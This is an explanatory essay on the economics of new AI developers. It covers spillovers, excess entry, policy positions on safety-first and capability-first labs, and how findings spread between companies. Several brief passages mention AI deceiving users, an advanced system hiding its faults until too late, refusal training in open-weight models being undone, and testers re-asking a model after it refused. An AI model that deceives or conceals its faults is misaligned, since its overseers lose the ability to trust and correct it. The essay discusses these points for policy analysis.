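# Spillovers from safety research and capability research by new AI developers

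## What a new AI developer does to others, and how economists count it

A new AI developer is a company that has recently begun AI research or is about to begin it. Economists call it an entrant, and they call existing developers incumbents. An entrant's founders and investors weigh what they hope to earn against what they will have to spend, but the company also affects other people. Rival firms read its papers and copy its methods, and they also lose customers to it. Users may get more from its product than they pay for it. Members of the public who have never dealt with the company bear part of the harm if its systems go wrong. Effects like these, for which the company neither pays nor receives payment, are called spillovers or, in most economics textbooks, externalities.

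The size and direction of these spillovers depend partly on what the company works on. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Safety research aims to make them less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to do what people intend), interpretability (finding out why a system does what it does), evaluation, and safeguards against misuse. Both kinds of research can help or harm outsiders. A cheaper way to train models can benefit the people who use them a great deal, and a laboratory with safety as its purpose can still prompt its rivals to move faster.

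Investors have recently funded many such experiments. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 "neolabs", independent research laboratories that opened within a two-year period and together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product, and slightly more than half had published any code.

### Three kinds of entrant

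Discovery Loop is a capability-first laboratory that Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, started in August 2026 with three colleagues from Google. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced that it had raised $1.2 billion to build AI that can solve important problems in machine learning, science and engineering. According to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026), the central idea is to automate the cycle in which a researcher proposes a hypothesis, runs the experiment, judges the result and learns from it. The company will begin with machine-learning research and be its own first customer. It says it has already run more than 5,000 automatic cycles in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, improve its models and infrastructure.

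Flapping Airplanes, another capability-first laboratory, is seeking findings that would spread more easily. It raised $1 billion to look for ways to train and run models with less data and computing power, and Ámbito's *Neolabs* points out that such a method could become an input for companies that already operate at large scale.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a laboratory that was founded to pursue safety and aims to become a frontier developer, one that trains models close to the most capable of their time. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, founded it in June 2024 to build a single product, a safe superintelligence, meaning a system that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. Singh reports that SSI intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them, and puts its funding at $8 billion; Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary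 language model* gives $7 billion. SSI had no product when the chipmaker Nvidia bought a stake in July 2026. SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). In August, Globes called its operations a mystery, though one investor was promising a first model within days. SSI can therefore affect other people through its work on safety, its capability research, its huge purchases of computing power and its secrecy.

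Companies can supply safety tools and evaluations without training a frontier model. Mint Security raised $35 million for a platform meant to secure AI agents inside large businesses, according to a SecurityWeek report relayed by the aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. That is about 3 per cent of Discovery Loop's round. A business that buys such a tool pays to protect its own systems, so the supplier captures more of the benefit as revenue, and less spills over to others, than when a laboratory publishes a safety method for anyone to use.

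### The four spillovers

**Knowledge used by others (K)** is what an entrant's findings are worth to other developers and researchers, minus anything they pay for them. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) gives the standard reasoning for expecting K to be positive. Early inventors make later breakthroughs possible without collecting the profit on them, and copying or extending an invention is easier than making it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this reasoning to safety research, because it produces ideas and algorithms, which spread more easily than machines, and because its exploratory part requires a large outlay before there is any result to sell.

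Trout also distinguishes safety work that attracts customers from safety work that does not. A firm that reduces its model's hallucinations (false claims that the model presents as fact) attracts customers, so competition encourages that work. Work on rare catastrophes attracts few customers, however valuable it is to everyone. If he is right, K and the entrant's own profit will often diverge for the research that matters most to the public. Trout works for an AI underwriting company and argues for compulsory insurance, and his case here rests more on reasoning than on measurements. How far findings spread between AI developers is a separate empirical question.

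**Benefit to users above the price they pay (C).** Someone who would pay $50 a month for a model and gets it for $20 is $30 better off. But the entrant's contribution is only the improvement over what that person would have used instead. If a rival model at the same price was worth $45 to her, the gain is $5. Even small gains can add up across many users. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so an improvement worth $1 a year to each of them would be worth at least $700 million a year.

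**Business stolen from rivals (B).** Economists use "stolen" here without implying wrongdoing. If a customer who brought an incumbent $10 of profit switches to the entrant and brings it the same profit, the $10 moves between firms without making society richer. The entrant's accounts include that $10, so anyone calculating the social total has to subtract it. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, treat K and B as opposing effects on the same rivals and find that the knowledge effect is larger among American firms.

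**Added public risk (R)** is the change in expected harm to people outside the company, and it is negative when the company makes them safer. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If a company raises by one in ten thousand the chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $1 trillion, its R is $100 million, even though the accident will almost certainly never happen. Bengio and colleagues sort the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. Lost autonomy is much harder to price than a cyberattack.

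R also includes harm caused through rivals, for instance if they cut corners to keep up. It excludes any damages the company would actually have to pay, because those already reduce its profit. This exclusion matters little for the largest accidents, since a firm cannot pay out more than it has and the rest of the loss falls on other people.

A company's stated purpose does not determine the sign of R. Bryan and Teodoridis suggest that competition to build better coding assistants may make AI more controllable, even if no one involved is trying to make it safer. A safety laboratory could raise R if it developed stronger systems faster than it learned to control them.

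### Adding them up

The net spillover, E, is the sum of the four terms with their proper signs:

E = C + K − B − R

The social value of entry is the company's private profit plus E. Private profit here means what remains after the company pays market prices for staff, computing power and capital.

The main danger in using the formula is double counting. Suppose Flapping Airplanes finds a much cheaper way to train models and its rivals adopt it. The rivals save money, which raises K, but they may also build dangerous systems sooner, which raises R. Both effects belong in the sum, since some people gain and others lose. Lowering K because the finding is dangerous and then subtracting the same danger under R would count the harm twice. With safety findings, the risk is counting a benefit twice. If rivals copy a safeguard, the research costs they save belong in K, and the harm averted belongs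 only in R, as a negative number.

The simplest rule is to count gains to the entrant's own users in C, and gains to a rival's users in K when they come from something the rival has learned. If a rival cuts its price in response to the entrant, what it loses on sales it would have made anyway equals what its customers gain, so both can be left out of B and C.

Three invented cases, in millions of dollars, show how the terms interact.

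| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private profit | −20 | 200 | 200 |
| Knowledge used by others (K) | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Benefit to users (C) | 10 | 150 | 150 |
| Business stolen (B) | 15 | 180 | 180 |
| Added public risk (R) | −5 | 100 | 400 |
| Net spillover (E) | 60 | −80 | −380 |
| Social value of entry | 40 | 120 | −180 |

Case 1 might be a small safety laboratory that publishes its findings. Its entry would be worth 40 to society, but the founders would lose 20, so they will not start it unless someone covers the loss.

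Case 2 might be a popular frontier developer. Its spillovers are negative on balance, mostly because its revenue comes from customers who already had a supplier. Society still gains 120, which would be lost under a ban. The negative E means that the company's profit of 200 overstates its total value to society. That could be a reason to make the company reduce its risk or pay for it, rather than keep it out.

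Case 3 differs from case 2 only in the risk. Entry now costs society 180, but the company still enters because its own profit is still 200. Entry harms society once R exceeds 220. For the trillion-dollar accident, case 2 corresponds to an added chance of one in 10,000 and case 3 to one in 2,500. Whether entry benefits society depends on this difference, but nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented accident that finely.

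A positive spillover is also not enough to justify a subsidy. If the profit in case 1 were 20 instead of −20, E would still be 60 and the social value of entry would rise to 80, but the founders would go ahead without a grant, so a grant would achieve nothing. Dean described Discovery Loop's funding round as oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more than the company took. The company therefore did not need public money to start, whatever its spillovers turn out to be. Governments cannot decide what to do from the sign of E alone, because the right choice in each situation depends on the policy instruments they have.

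### Compared with what?

Each spillover is the difference between what happens with the new company and what would have happened without it, when the same people and money would have been used elsewhere. Ignoring those other uses is an easy mistake, and it makes any laboratory's effects, good or bad, look larger than they are.

If the researchers in case 1 would otherwise have stayed with an incumbent, and their work there would have produced 50 of K and the same reduction of 5 in public risk, then only 10 of K is new, and none of the reduction in risk is. E falls from 60 to 5, and the social value of entry falls from 40 to −15. A grant that created this company would leave society worse off, even though the company produces the same output as before.

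It is often unclear what would have happened if a real company had not been founded. All four founders of Discovery Loop came from Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, took part in the funding round, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. Without the new company, the founders might have gone on improving Google's models or joined a competitor. Infobae, drawing on Reuters, reports that several leaders of Google's Gemini model left on the day the new company appeared, in the middle of a reorganisation, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had each hired a prominent Google researcher that summer. Either way, much of their capability research would probably have gone ahead, and the new company's own contribution to K and R is whatever its methods, speed and secrecy change. Similarly, an investor who missed this round can put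 the same sum into another neolab.

The same test applies to a ban. Bryan and Teodoridis stress that a regulator cannot know the benefits and harms of the work scientists would turn to instead. They borrow an example from the economist Joshua Gans, in which one way of building AI models has proved useful and visibly harmful, while the effects of another are still unknown. Penalizing work on the first may push firms towards the second, which could be just as dangerous and less useful. This is a good reason to ask what researchers would move to, but not to assume that it would be worse.

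### Why free entry can attract too many firms

Business stealing can draw too many firms into a market even where there is no public risk. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, proved this with a two-stage model. Firms first decide whether to pay a fixed set-up cost and enter, and those that enter then compete. They assume that the price stays above marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) and that each firm sells less as more firms enter. One more entrant then adds its own profit to the total surplus, but the existing firms cut their output, and society loses the gap between price and marginal cost on every unit they no longer make. Firms keep entering until the last one expects to earn nothing. That firm adds no profit but still causes the loss, so its entry makes society poorer. In one of their examples, with identical products and a straight-line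 demand curve, a market that would do best with three firms attracts seven, and one that would do best with eight attracts twenty-six. Having seven firms instead of three wastes 7.8 per cent of the surplus that the market could yield if setting up were free.

Frontier AI resembles this market in that each new developer must pay the large fixed cost of training a model, but the assumption of identical products fits it less well. Mankiw and Whinston found that variety can reverse the result. An entrant that offers something different creates value for users that it cannot capture in its price, so too few firms may enter. They also found that the waste from excess entry approaches zero as set-up costs do, provided that competition drives prices down to cost. A seller of safety tools with $35 million is therefore less of a concern here than a laboratory with billions to spend on computing power.

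Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, extended the theorem and confirmed the opposite case, in which too few firms enter because a newcomer increases the business of existing firms. A supplier of evaluations might increase the business of the developers who buy from it, if a credible test helps them sell. The comparison is loose because the theorem concerns competitors in a single market, and the supplier is in a different market from the developers.

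Economists need many comparable markets to measure excess entry. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, one of the first attempts to estimate the loss, used data from 135 American metropolitan areas to estimate how listening and revenue varied with the number of stations. Frontier developers sell into something much closer to one world market, so economists can't make a similar comparison. Even a perfect estimate of this kind would cover only profit, C and B, because Mankiw and Whinston's calculation includes only the firms in a market and their customers. It would leave out K and R, which may well be the larger terms for a developer whose discoveries reach its rivals and whose accidents could affect anyone.

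## Four positions on new developers

Researchers, investors and campaigners disagree about whether AI needs more developers, and most take one of four positions. Supporters of safety entrants want governments and charities to help new companies that work on safety. Advocates of open entry want anyone to be free to start an AI company, including a capability laboratory. Advocates of limits want only a few companies to train frontier models, though they welcome suppliers of safety tools. Sceptics distrust newcomers, even those who enter to work on safety.

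| | Capability-first laboratory | Safety-first laboratory that trains frontier models | Seller of safety tools and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of safety entrants | No special help | Divided | Help it |
| Advocates of open entry | Allow it | Allow it | Allow it |
| Advocates of limits | Keep it out | Keep it out | Welcome it |
| Sceptics | Oppose it | Distrust it | Useful if the law makes every developer adopt its methods |

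Few people object to a company like Mint Security. People disagree most about a company like SSI, which wants to reach the frontier for the sake of safety. Many people agree with parts of more than one position, and several of the most vocal have money or careers at stake.

### Support entrants that work on safety

Supporters start from the idea of a public good, something that many people can use at once and that its maker can't easily charge for. Suppose a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users would cost $30 million to invent and be worth $10 million to each of ten developers. Together they would gain $100 million, but none will spend $30 million to gain $10 million, so nobody invents it. People outside the industry lose too, because the method would have made them safer.

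Trout, whose version of this argument concerns exploratory research, accepts that firms already do plenty of routine safety work. For example, they have refined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. But he notes that many experts doubt such refinements will be enough for much more capable systems. These experts want systems that are safe by design or come with mathematical guarantees, which would require scientific breakthroughs. The fields involved are also very young. Trout wrote in 2025 that research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems was less than a year old, and that mechanistic interpretability, which traces the computations inside a neural network, was about five years old.

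Trout also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts said safety research should have more priority, or much more. When the question's examples of safety research included biased decisions by AI, the total stayed the same but fewer people chose "much more". He infers that experts see catastrophic risks as the most neglected. This is plausible, but the survey measures what researchers want, and researchers in most fields want more research.

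Public grants are the usual remedy for this kind of shortage, and Trout considers them essential. He also proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. If they did so through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, they would all pay into a joint research programme, and no one could use the results without having contributed. He admits that such an insurer would not fund speculative new ways of building AI unrelated to its customers' existing products.

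Trout's remedies do not require any new AI developers. The public-good argument supports more safety research, whoever does it, and an incumbent could do it with a grant. Supporters of new companies therefore need a further argument, and they usually offer two.

The first position rests on reports from founders of safety organisations that they turn away many applicants who could do useful work, and that some of these would otherwise take jobs improving capabilities at large technology companies. If so, a new organisation adds research that would not have happened elsewhere. The invented laboratory in case 1 failed this test because its researchers already had equally useful jobs. Supporters add that little is lost if the organisation fails, since its staff can take their added experience to another one.

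The second concerns money. Venture investors have far more of it than charities, and a company that loses one investor can look for another, whereas a non-profit may depend on two or three donors. A company can also learn from its sales whether anyone wants its work, which it can't learn from a grant. And once a safety product is on the market, a government can require developers to buy it.

In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston makes the commercial case as an investor. He is a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and runs the Safe AI Fund, which backs companies that sell protection against the risks of AI. One of them, Lucid Computing, uses cryptography to prove where a model is running. Another is the AI Underwriting Company, where Trout works. Ralston compares AI safety to cybersecurity, which he describes as a $300 billion industry that makes online business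 possible instead of slowing it down. He expects safety companies to do the same for AI, and so to earn money for their investors while making everyone else safer.

But customers buy cybersecurity mostly to protect themselves. Ralston concedes that profit alone is unlikely to deal with the most serious dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten human survival, and that addressing them requires public investment and international cooperation. His fund therefore covers safety research that Trout thought the market might provide anyway, and leaves out the research Trout was worried about.

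The two halves of the case are also in tension. If a start-up can patent the deception detector or keep it secret, it could license the detector to the ten developers at $5 million each and earn $50 million on an outlay of $30 million. If the developers can copy it for free, the start-up earns nothing. The more a finding resembles a public good, the less a private company can earn from it. Supporters reply that a secret safety method is better than one that nobody invents, which is true as long as the company's researchers would not have published the same thing elsewhere.

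The best-known example of a company giving its method away is Volvo, then a medium-sized Swedish carmaker, which let its competitors use its three-point seat belt in 1959 (Arbel, 2026, *Catalytic Regulation*). Safety had a poor record as a selling point. Three years earlier, Ford had offered seat belts for an extra $9, and the campaign gave it no advantage over its rivals.

Arbel does not want to rely on such generosity. In his AI Frontiers essay, he proposes that governments reward safety work with tax credits and preference in government purchasing. He argues that these incentives impose no compliance costs and don't slow development, so politicians who dislike regulation can vote for them. Volvo was already an established company in 1959, and Arbel's incentives would not especially favour newcomers either. A tax credit is worth most to a firm that already makes a profit, because a start-up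 that owes no tax gains from it only if the government pays it in cash or lets the company use it later.

Founders are often unsure what to start. *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, opens with a post by someone at Coordinal Research, an organisation that works on automating safety research. The post lists objections raised against almost any plan: a company that evaluates models is doing the laboratories' work for them, a company that stops jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) is working on a problem that will soon go away, and automated research is really capability research. The author finds it hard to name a market, outside cybersecurity and evaluation, that is both large and important for safety. One reader asks who the customers would be, other than a big laboratory that buys the company.

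### Keep entry open to everyone

Advocates of open entry think a company doesn't need to help with AI safety to be worth having. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argues in the same discussion that almost all start-ups are good because they solve problems for people. He gives the examples of Midjourney, which makes images, and Suno, which makes music, and thinks they make the world better in the way that most companies in history have. He argues against a culture in which everything anyone does has to be good for AI safety.

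Habryka makes an exception for companies that bet on creating very powerful general AI or that use AI to speed up AI research. Discovery Loop seems to fall under this exception, since its founding idea is to automate the research cycle, starting with machine learning. His view therefore supports leaving most of the industry alone, but offers much less support for adding another frontier laboratory.

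Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) go further in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to help AI take over ordinary work, and they acknowledge at the outset that their critics expect the company's work to destroy the world. They complain that the critics have no standard argument to answer and that no evidence could refute the predictions of disaster. They expect safety research to succeed. If they are right, a new capability company adds little public risk (R), and its effects are mostly benefits to its users and to the rivals who learn from it.

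A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do the most good with limited resources, objected that the three founders had ruled out all non-empirical arguments. The objection matters for deciding whether to let new developers enter, because an unprecedented accident leaves no data until it happens, so a government that waits for data in effect allows entry. But the founders' complaint also has some merit, because a fear that no evidence could reduce would justify keeping every new developer out forever.

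Other advocates of open entry take the dangers more seriously. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research organisation Epoch AI, has put the chance that AI turns out badly for humanity at 15 per cent. He worries more about a small group of people gaining too much power, and about humans gradually losing influence, than about a violent takeover by machines. He therefore wants many developers in many places, and he opposes treating AI as a military technology. On this view, limiting the number of developers could increase the danger, because the government would choose which few companies hold the power.

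Advocates of open models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) also argue that a developer's claim that its model is safe is more credible if people outside the company can test it, and that outsiders can test a model much more thoroughly when they have their own copy. More developers, some of them releasing open models, would give independent researchers more systems to examine and compare. However, a developer can't take back an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

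Their last argument is that rules protect incumbents, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. The size of that cost is disputed. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated that the safety rules under discussion in the United States would add only 1 to 2 per cent to developers' costs. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* says he compared about $25 million for testing with $25 billion for training runs, though those two figures alone give just 0.1 per cent. It objects that the comparison works only if safety work is separate from everything else, and that developers already spend enormous sums on evaluating and monitoring their models as a normal part of building them.

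If developers can't separate testing from the rest of their work, $25 million may be far too low an estimate of what safety costs. But if they would do most of the testing anyway, the rules add less than its full cost. For newcomers, the burden relative to their size matters more. A bill of $25 million would be trivial for a company that spends $25 billion, and it would take about 2 per cent of the $1.2 billion that Discovery Loop raised. A small company with $35 million would lose most of its money. Legislators can avoid this by exempting small developers, as long as being small is a good sign that a developer's models are not dangerous.

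Advocates of open entry want governments to leave the number of developers alone and to act against harmful conduct when they find it, under the same rules for everyone. They can cite Bryan and Teodoridis's warning that regulators don't know what researchers would do instead. Most see no need for subsidies, since investors already fund new laboratories.

### Limit the number of frontier developers

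Advocates of limits point out that companies decide how fast to go but bear only a small part of the danger. Suppose that a developer worth $50 billion could halve a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion accident by testing its model for three more months. The delay would spare society $500 million in expected harm, but it would spare the owners only $25 million, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. With few rivals, the delay might cost the company $20 million in lost sales, and it would wait. If one more competitor raised that cost to $100 million, the company would release the model at once. Most of the lost sales would have gone to a rival, so the delay would have cost society much less than $100 million.

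Economists have begun to model races of this kind. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes one of them, Dziuda, an associate professor at the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy: "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes". She limits the claim to races where being first brings enormous rewards, and accepts that competition often benefits consumers and encourages innovation.

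Trout gives a reason to think newcomers feel the pressure more than other firms. Many AI start-ups run at large losses and often need new money. If one of them stops growing, its investors may leave, forcing it to close or sell to owners who want to grow faster. Its managers see falling behind as a much more likely way to fail than causing a rare catastrophe. Trout uses this to argue for compulsory insurance, not a limit on the number of developers, but the same reasoning can support a limit.

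The leaders of existing laboratories have recently made similar complaints. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they can't safely slow down on their own and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. One of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, called it absurd to race ahead "at all costs" once one has understood the stakes. These people know the pressure first-hand, but they also work for incumbents, which would gain from any rule that made it harder to start a competitor. Asking for everyone to slow down is also different from asking for fewer companies, since a government could make ten developers test for longer without closing any of them.

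Advocates of limits distrust only part of the industry. In *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, one participant maintains that every company founded to build general-purpose frontier AI has done more harm than good, but that narrow companies with almost no chance of speeding up general AI are probably beneficial. Another participant rates companies that work on interpretability, alignment, evaluation or security, such as Goodfire and Gray Swan, as good on balance, and those that set out to build general AI without a serious commitment to safety as bad. The same participant considers companies that apply AI to one kind of problem debatable, along with companies like Anthropic, which keep up with the frontier while investing heavily in alignment.

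Funders who accept this view would fund safety suppliers and refuse to back new frontier laboratories, whatever the founders intend. Governments would require licences for frontier training, or make it conditional on safeguards that few companies could afford. A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggests a voluntary limit, in which a start-up could sell someone the right to buy it for $1 billion. If the start-up later became worth $5 billion, the buyer would take the extra $4 billion, so the founders would have no financial reason to push its value above $1 billion.

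Someone replied that OpenAI had tried something similar by capping its investors' profits, and that it hadn't worked. The proposer answered that a cap at 100 times the original investment has the opposite effect, because it encourages investors to favour strategies that could return more than that. The two do differ, but the option is also flawed, because its holder wants the company to become as valuable as possible and will own the company after using the option.

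A legal limit on new developers has larger problems. It binds only companies that one country can regulate, so if the most dangerous competitor is abroad, the limit may just reduce the number of careful developers. It also shields existing developers from new competitors. Advocates of limits can answer that a leader without close rivals has time to stop and test its systems. That helps only if the leader chooses to use the time this way, and a limit on entry gives it no reason to.

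### Distrust safety-motivated entry too

The sceptics argue partly from history. *What just happened?*, by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, recounts how people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic who set out to make AI safe did much of the work that made it powerful. OpenAI's alignment researchers developed RLHF and applied it to language models, which led to InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. A neighbouring team built WebGPT, which could browse the internet, and some of its members justified the project as a way to make models more honest. According to the author, ChatGPT grew out of InstructGPT and WebGPT. When OpenAI released it, many billions of dollars flowed into AI.

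Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, has argued that the method mattered less than this account suggests, because training ChatGPT on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. The author responds with OpenAI's own finding that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion that had learned only from examples. This is good evidence that RLHF made models much more pleasant to use. But it can't show how much later a product like ChatGPT would have arrived if alignment researchers had not been involved, and the size of their effect depends on that delay.

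The author is more interested in how the researchers justified themselves. A favourite argument was that making progress early is safer, because if developers hold back now, computing power and untried ideas will build up into an "overhang" that someone will later use all at once in a sudden and dangerous leap. The author objects that people used this argument to defend speeding up whichever input they happened to be working on. Each assumed that some other input would keep the overall pace down, but if enough people assume this, no input is left to do so.

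*What just happened?* argues that people who repeatedly bring about the opposite of what they intended should not receive great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them to account. The author wants researchers and donors to choose their employers and grantees according to who is willing to discuss this record honestly. The paper does not claim that faster progress has been bad for the world, which its author considers too hard to judge.

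People disagree about how far the record applies to future entrants. A common argument against applying it is that, ten years ago, people worried about safety made up a large share of the few who took general AI seriously, so they had an unusually large effect on its development. On this view, the whole industry now takes general AI seriously, and one more safety researcher speeds it up very little. Sceptics answer that people who think hard and independently about where AI is heading still supply many of the ideas that others build. The first argument is stronger for a small supplier of evaluations than for a new laboratory with billions to spend.

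*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a sceptical conclusion without accusing anyone of bad faith. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. The essay rests on four premises:

1. Laboratories with more capable AI improve it faster than laboratories with less capable AI.
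2. Cautious laboratories, which hold themselves to higher safety standards, advance more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless laboratories are more likely to cause human extinction.
4. Without a strong campaign for regulation, cautious laboratories will adopt more of the new safety standards than reckless ones will.

Suppose researchers show that models need an additional safeguard. No law requires it, so only the cautious laboratories adopt it, and it slows them down. Investors move their money to the reckless laboratories, whose better models also help them build the next generation sooner. Their lead grows until what the cautious laboratories do hardly matters. If nobody had discovered the safeguard, the cautious laboratories would have stayed close enough to take the lead through a lucky breakthrough.

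The premises make it possible for the research to do more harm than good, but whether it does depends on how much safer it makes those who adopt it and how far they fall behind. Suppose a cautious and a reckless laboratory are equally likely to lead, and the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if the cautious one leads and 15 per cent if the reckless one does. The overall risk is then 10 per cent. If a new method cuts the cautious laboratory's figure to 2 per cent but slows it down, the overall risk rises only if its chance of leading falls below about 38 per cent. If the reckless laboratory also adopts enough of the method to cut its own figure to 12 per cent, the cautious one's chance of leading would have to fall below 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how much even slight adoption by the reckless laboratory would weaken the argument.

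The two readers who commented on the essay agree with it, and the best objections are the author's own. One is that even the worst laboratories may adopt some safety research, which would change the result in the example, though the author thinks financial pressure makes this unlikely. Another concerns the second premise, which the author calls perhaps the weakest. If research makes testing cheaper, cautious laboratories may hardly slow down. Alexander's estimate of 1 to 2 per cent, if right, also supports this objection, while his critic's doubts about the estimate support the sceptics.

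The author also considers whether caution might give a developer a competitive advantage. Businesses may prefer a supplier that won't leak their data, but their concerns may have little to do with human extinction. Investors may avoid laboratories that risk a public disaster, but the author replies that if they did, they would be funding much more safety work and pressing for stricter rules. A reckless laboratory might also suffer a failure so bad that it has to start again, though a sufficiently advanced system could hide its faults until it was too late.

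The author therefore wants donors to put regulation first by spending more on lobbying and advocacy, and to take the money from research if there is no other source. Once the law makes every laboratory meet the same standards, new safety findings slow all of them down together, and companies that evade the rules pay fines and lose customers. The sceptics who accept this argument would then have little reason to oppose the safety suppliers that Ralston wants to fund.

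### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement is about how easily findings spread beyond the company that makes them. The public-good argument holds only if they spread easily, since a laboratory that could keep its discoveries to itself would collect the reward for them. The sceptics' history also depends on findings spreading, because RLHF could speed up the industry only if other developers adopted it. If capability findings spread but safety findings do not, a laboratory that does both could harm the public even though most of its work is on safety.

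It also matters whether safety knowledge lowers risk once it has spread. Trout and Ralston mostly assume that it does. The four-premise argument gives one reason it might not. Another is that a developer that feels safer may decide to go faster, which could happen even if every laboratory adopts the same methods.

Advocates of limits and advocates of open entry both accept that competition makes companies work harder. They disagree about whether one more competitor leads companies to improve their products or to cut corners, and about whether a few powerful developers are more dangerous than many hurried ones. Someone could believe that safety findings spread widely and are purely beneficial, and still want SSI to stay small because of how other companies respond to its presence.

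Finally, they disagree about whether markets already fund the right firms. Investors have put billions of dollars into new laboratories, which advocates of open entry take as a sign that good projects can find money. Supporters of safety entrants reply that investors neglect research that nobody can sell.

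## How much research reaches other developers

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers). OpenAI said little about how it had trained o1, but within months several other developers had reasoning models too. They may have learned from OpenAI, or they may already have been close to the same idea. The knowledge spillover (K) from o1 is only the progress they owed to OpenAI, and nobody outside these companies can see how much that was.

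### How findings leave a company

Publishing a paper is the simplest way for a company to share a finding with other developers, because the company explains the method itself, but it is also the easiest way for the company to block. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that companies entering a market late can free-ride on the leader's research. The leader therefore has a reason to keep its best capability findings secret. It loses much less by giving away a safety method that attracts no customers, so companies will probably publish safety findings more freely than capability findings. The exception is work that would help an attacker, such as an exact description of how a developer's misuse filter works, which would help people get around it.

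Open models spread capabilities much better than they spread safety. Someone who downloads one gets everything it can do, without having to understand how its developer achieved it. The safeguards are less durable. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, a developer can't monitor or ban the users of downloaded copies. The report adds that people who have the weights (the model's trained parameters) can often undo the training that taught it to refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

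The arrival of a new developer can also change how much an incumbent shares. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse an incumbent that sets its price and openness knowing that an entrant will soon offer a competing model. Its customer is a company that builds applications and gets better at adapting the incumbent's model by using it. If this learning is weak, the incumbent releases everything, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. If the learning is stronger, the incumbent holds information back because disclosing it would make switching easier. If the learning is very strong, the incumbent cuts its fee and becomes more open again, since the customer's experience with its model is now enough to keep the customer from switching.

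In the middle case, the threat of entry reduces what everyone can learn from the incumbent, and that loss should be subtracted from the entrant's own K. The result is theoretical. Xu and colleagues mention that Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but not those of Muse Spark in 2026. This shows that companies change their minds about openness, but it doesn't explain why.

Researchers who change jobs take with them a lot of knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) observes that they move from laboratories with a lot of computing power to those with less, such as the French company Mistral, and also the other way. Richer laboratories attract them with higher pay. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A new employer can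 use almost any capability finding straight away, but it can use a safety finding only if it is willing to spend time and computing power on safety. A safety researcher who joins a company that is indifferent to safety may therefore change nothing there.

A product reveals something to other developers just by showing what is possible. Google DeepMind showed what AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, could do before it explained the details. Epoch AI recounts that a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months. On one measure of accuracy, the team's system scored about 80 per cent and AlphaFold 2 about 90. Safety is much harder to copy this way, because outsiders can see within minutes that a rival's model writes better code, but they can't tell why it hasn't deceived its users or whether it ever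 would.

Lastly, a developer can train its model on the answers of a better one, which the industry loosely calls distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) from Claude. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass on much of the ability of its reasoning model R1 to smaller models. On competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 80 per cent, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on its answers scored 73 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion parameters trained the same way scored 29 per cent.

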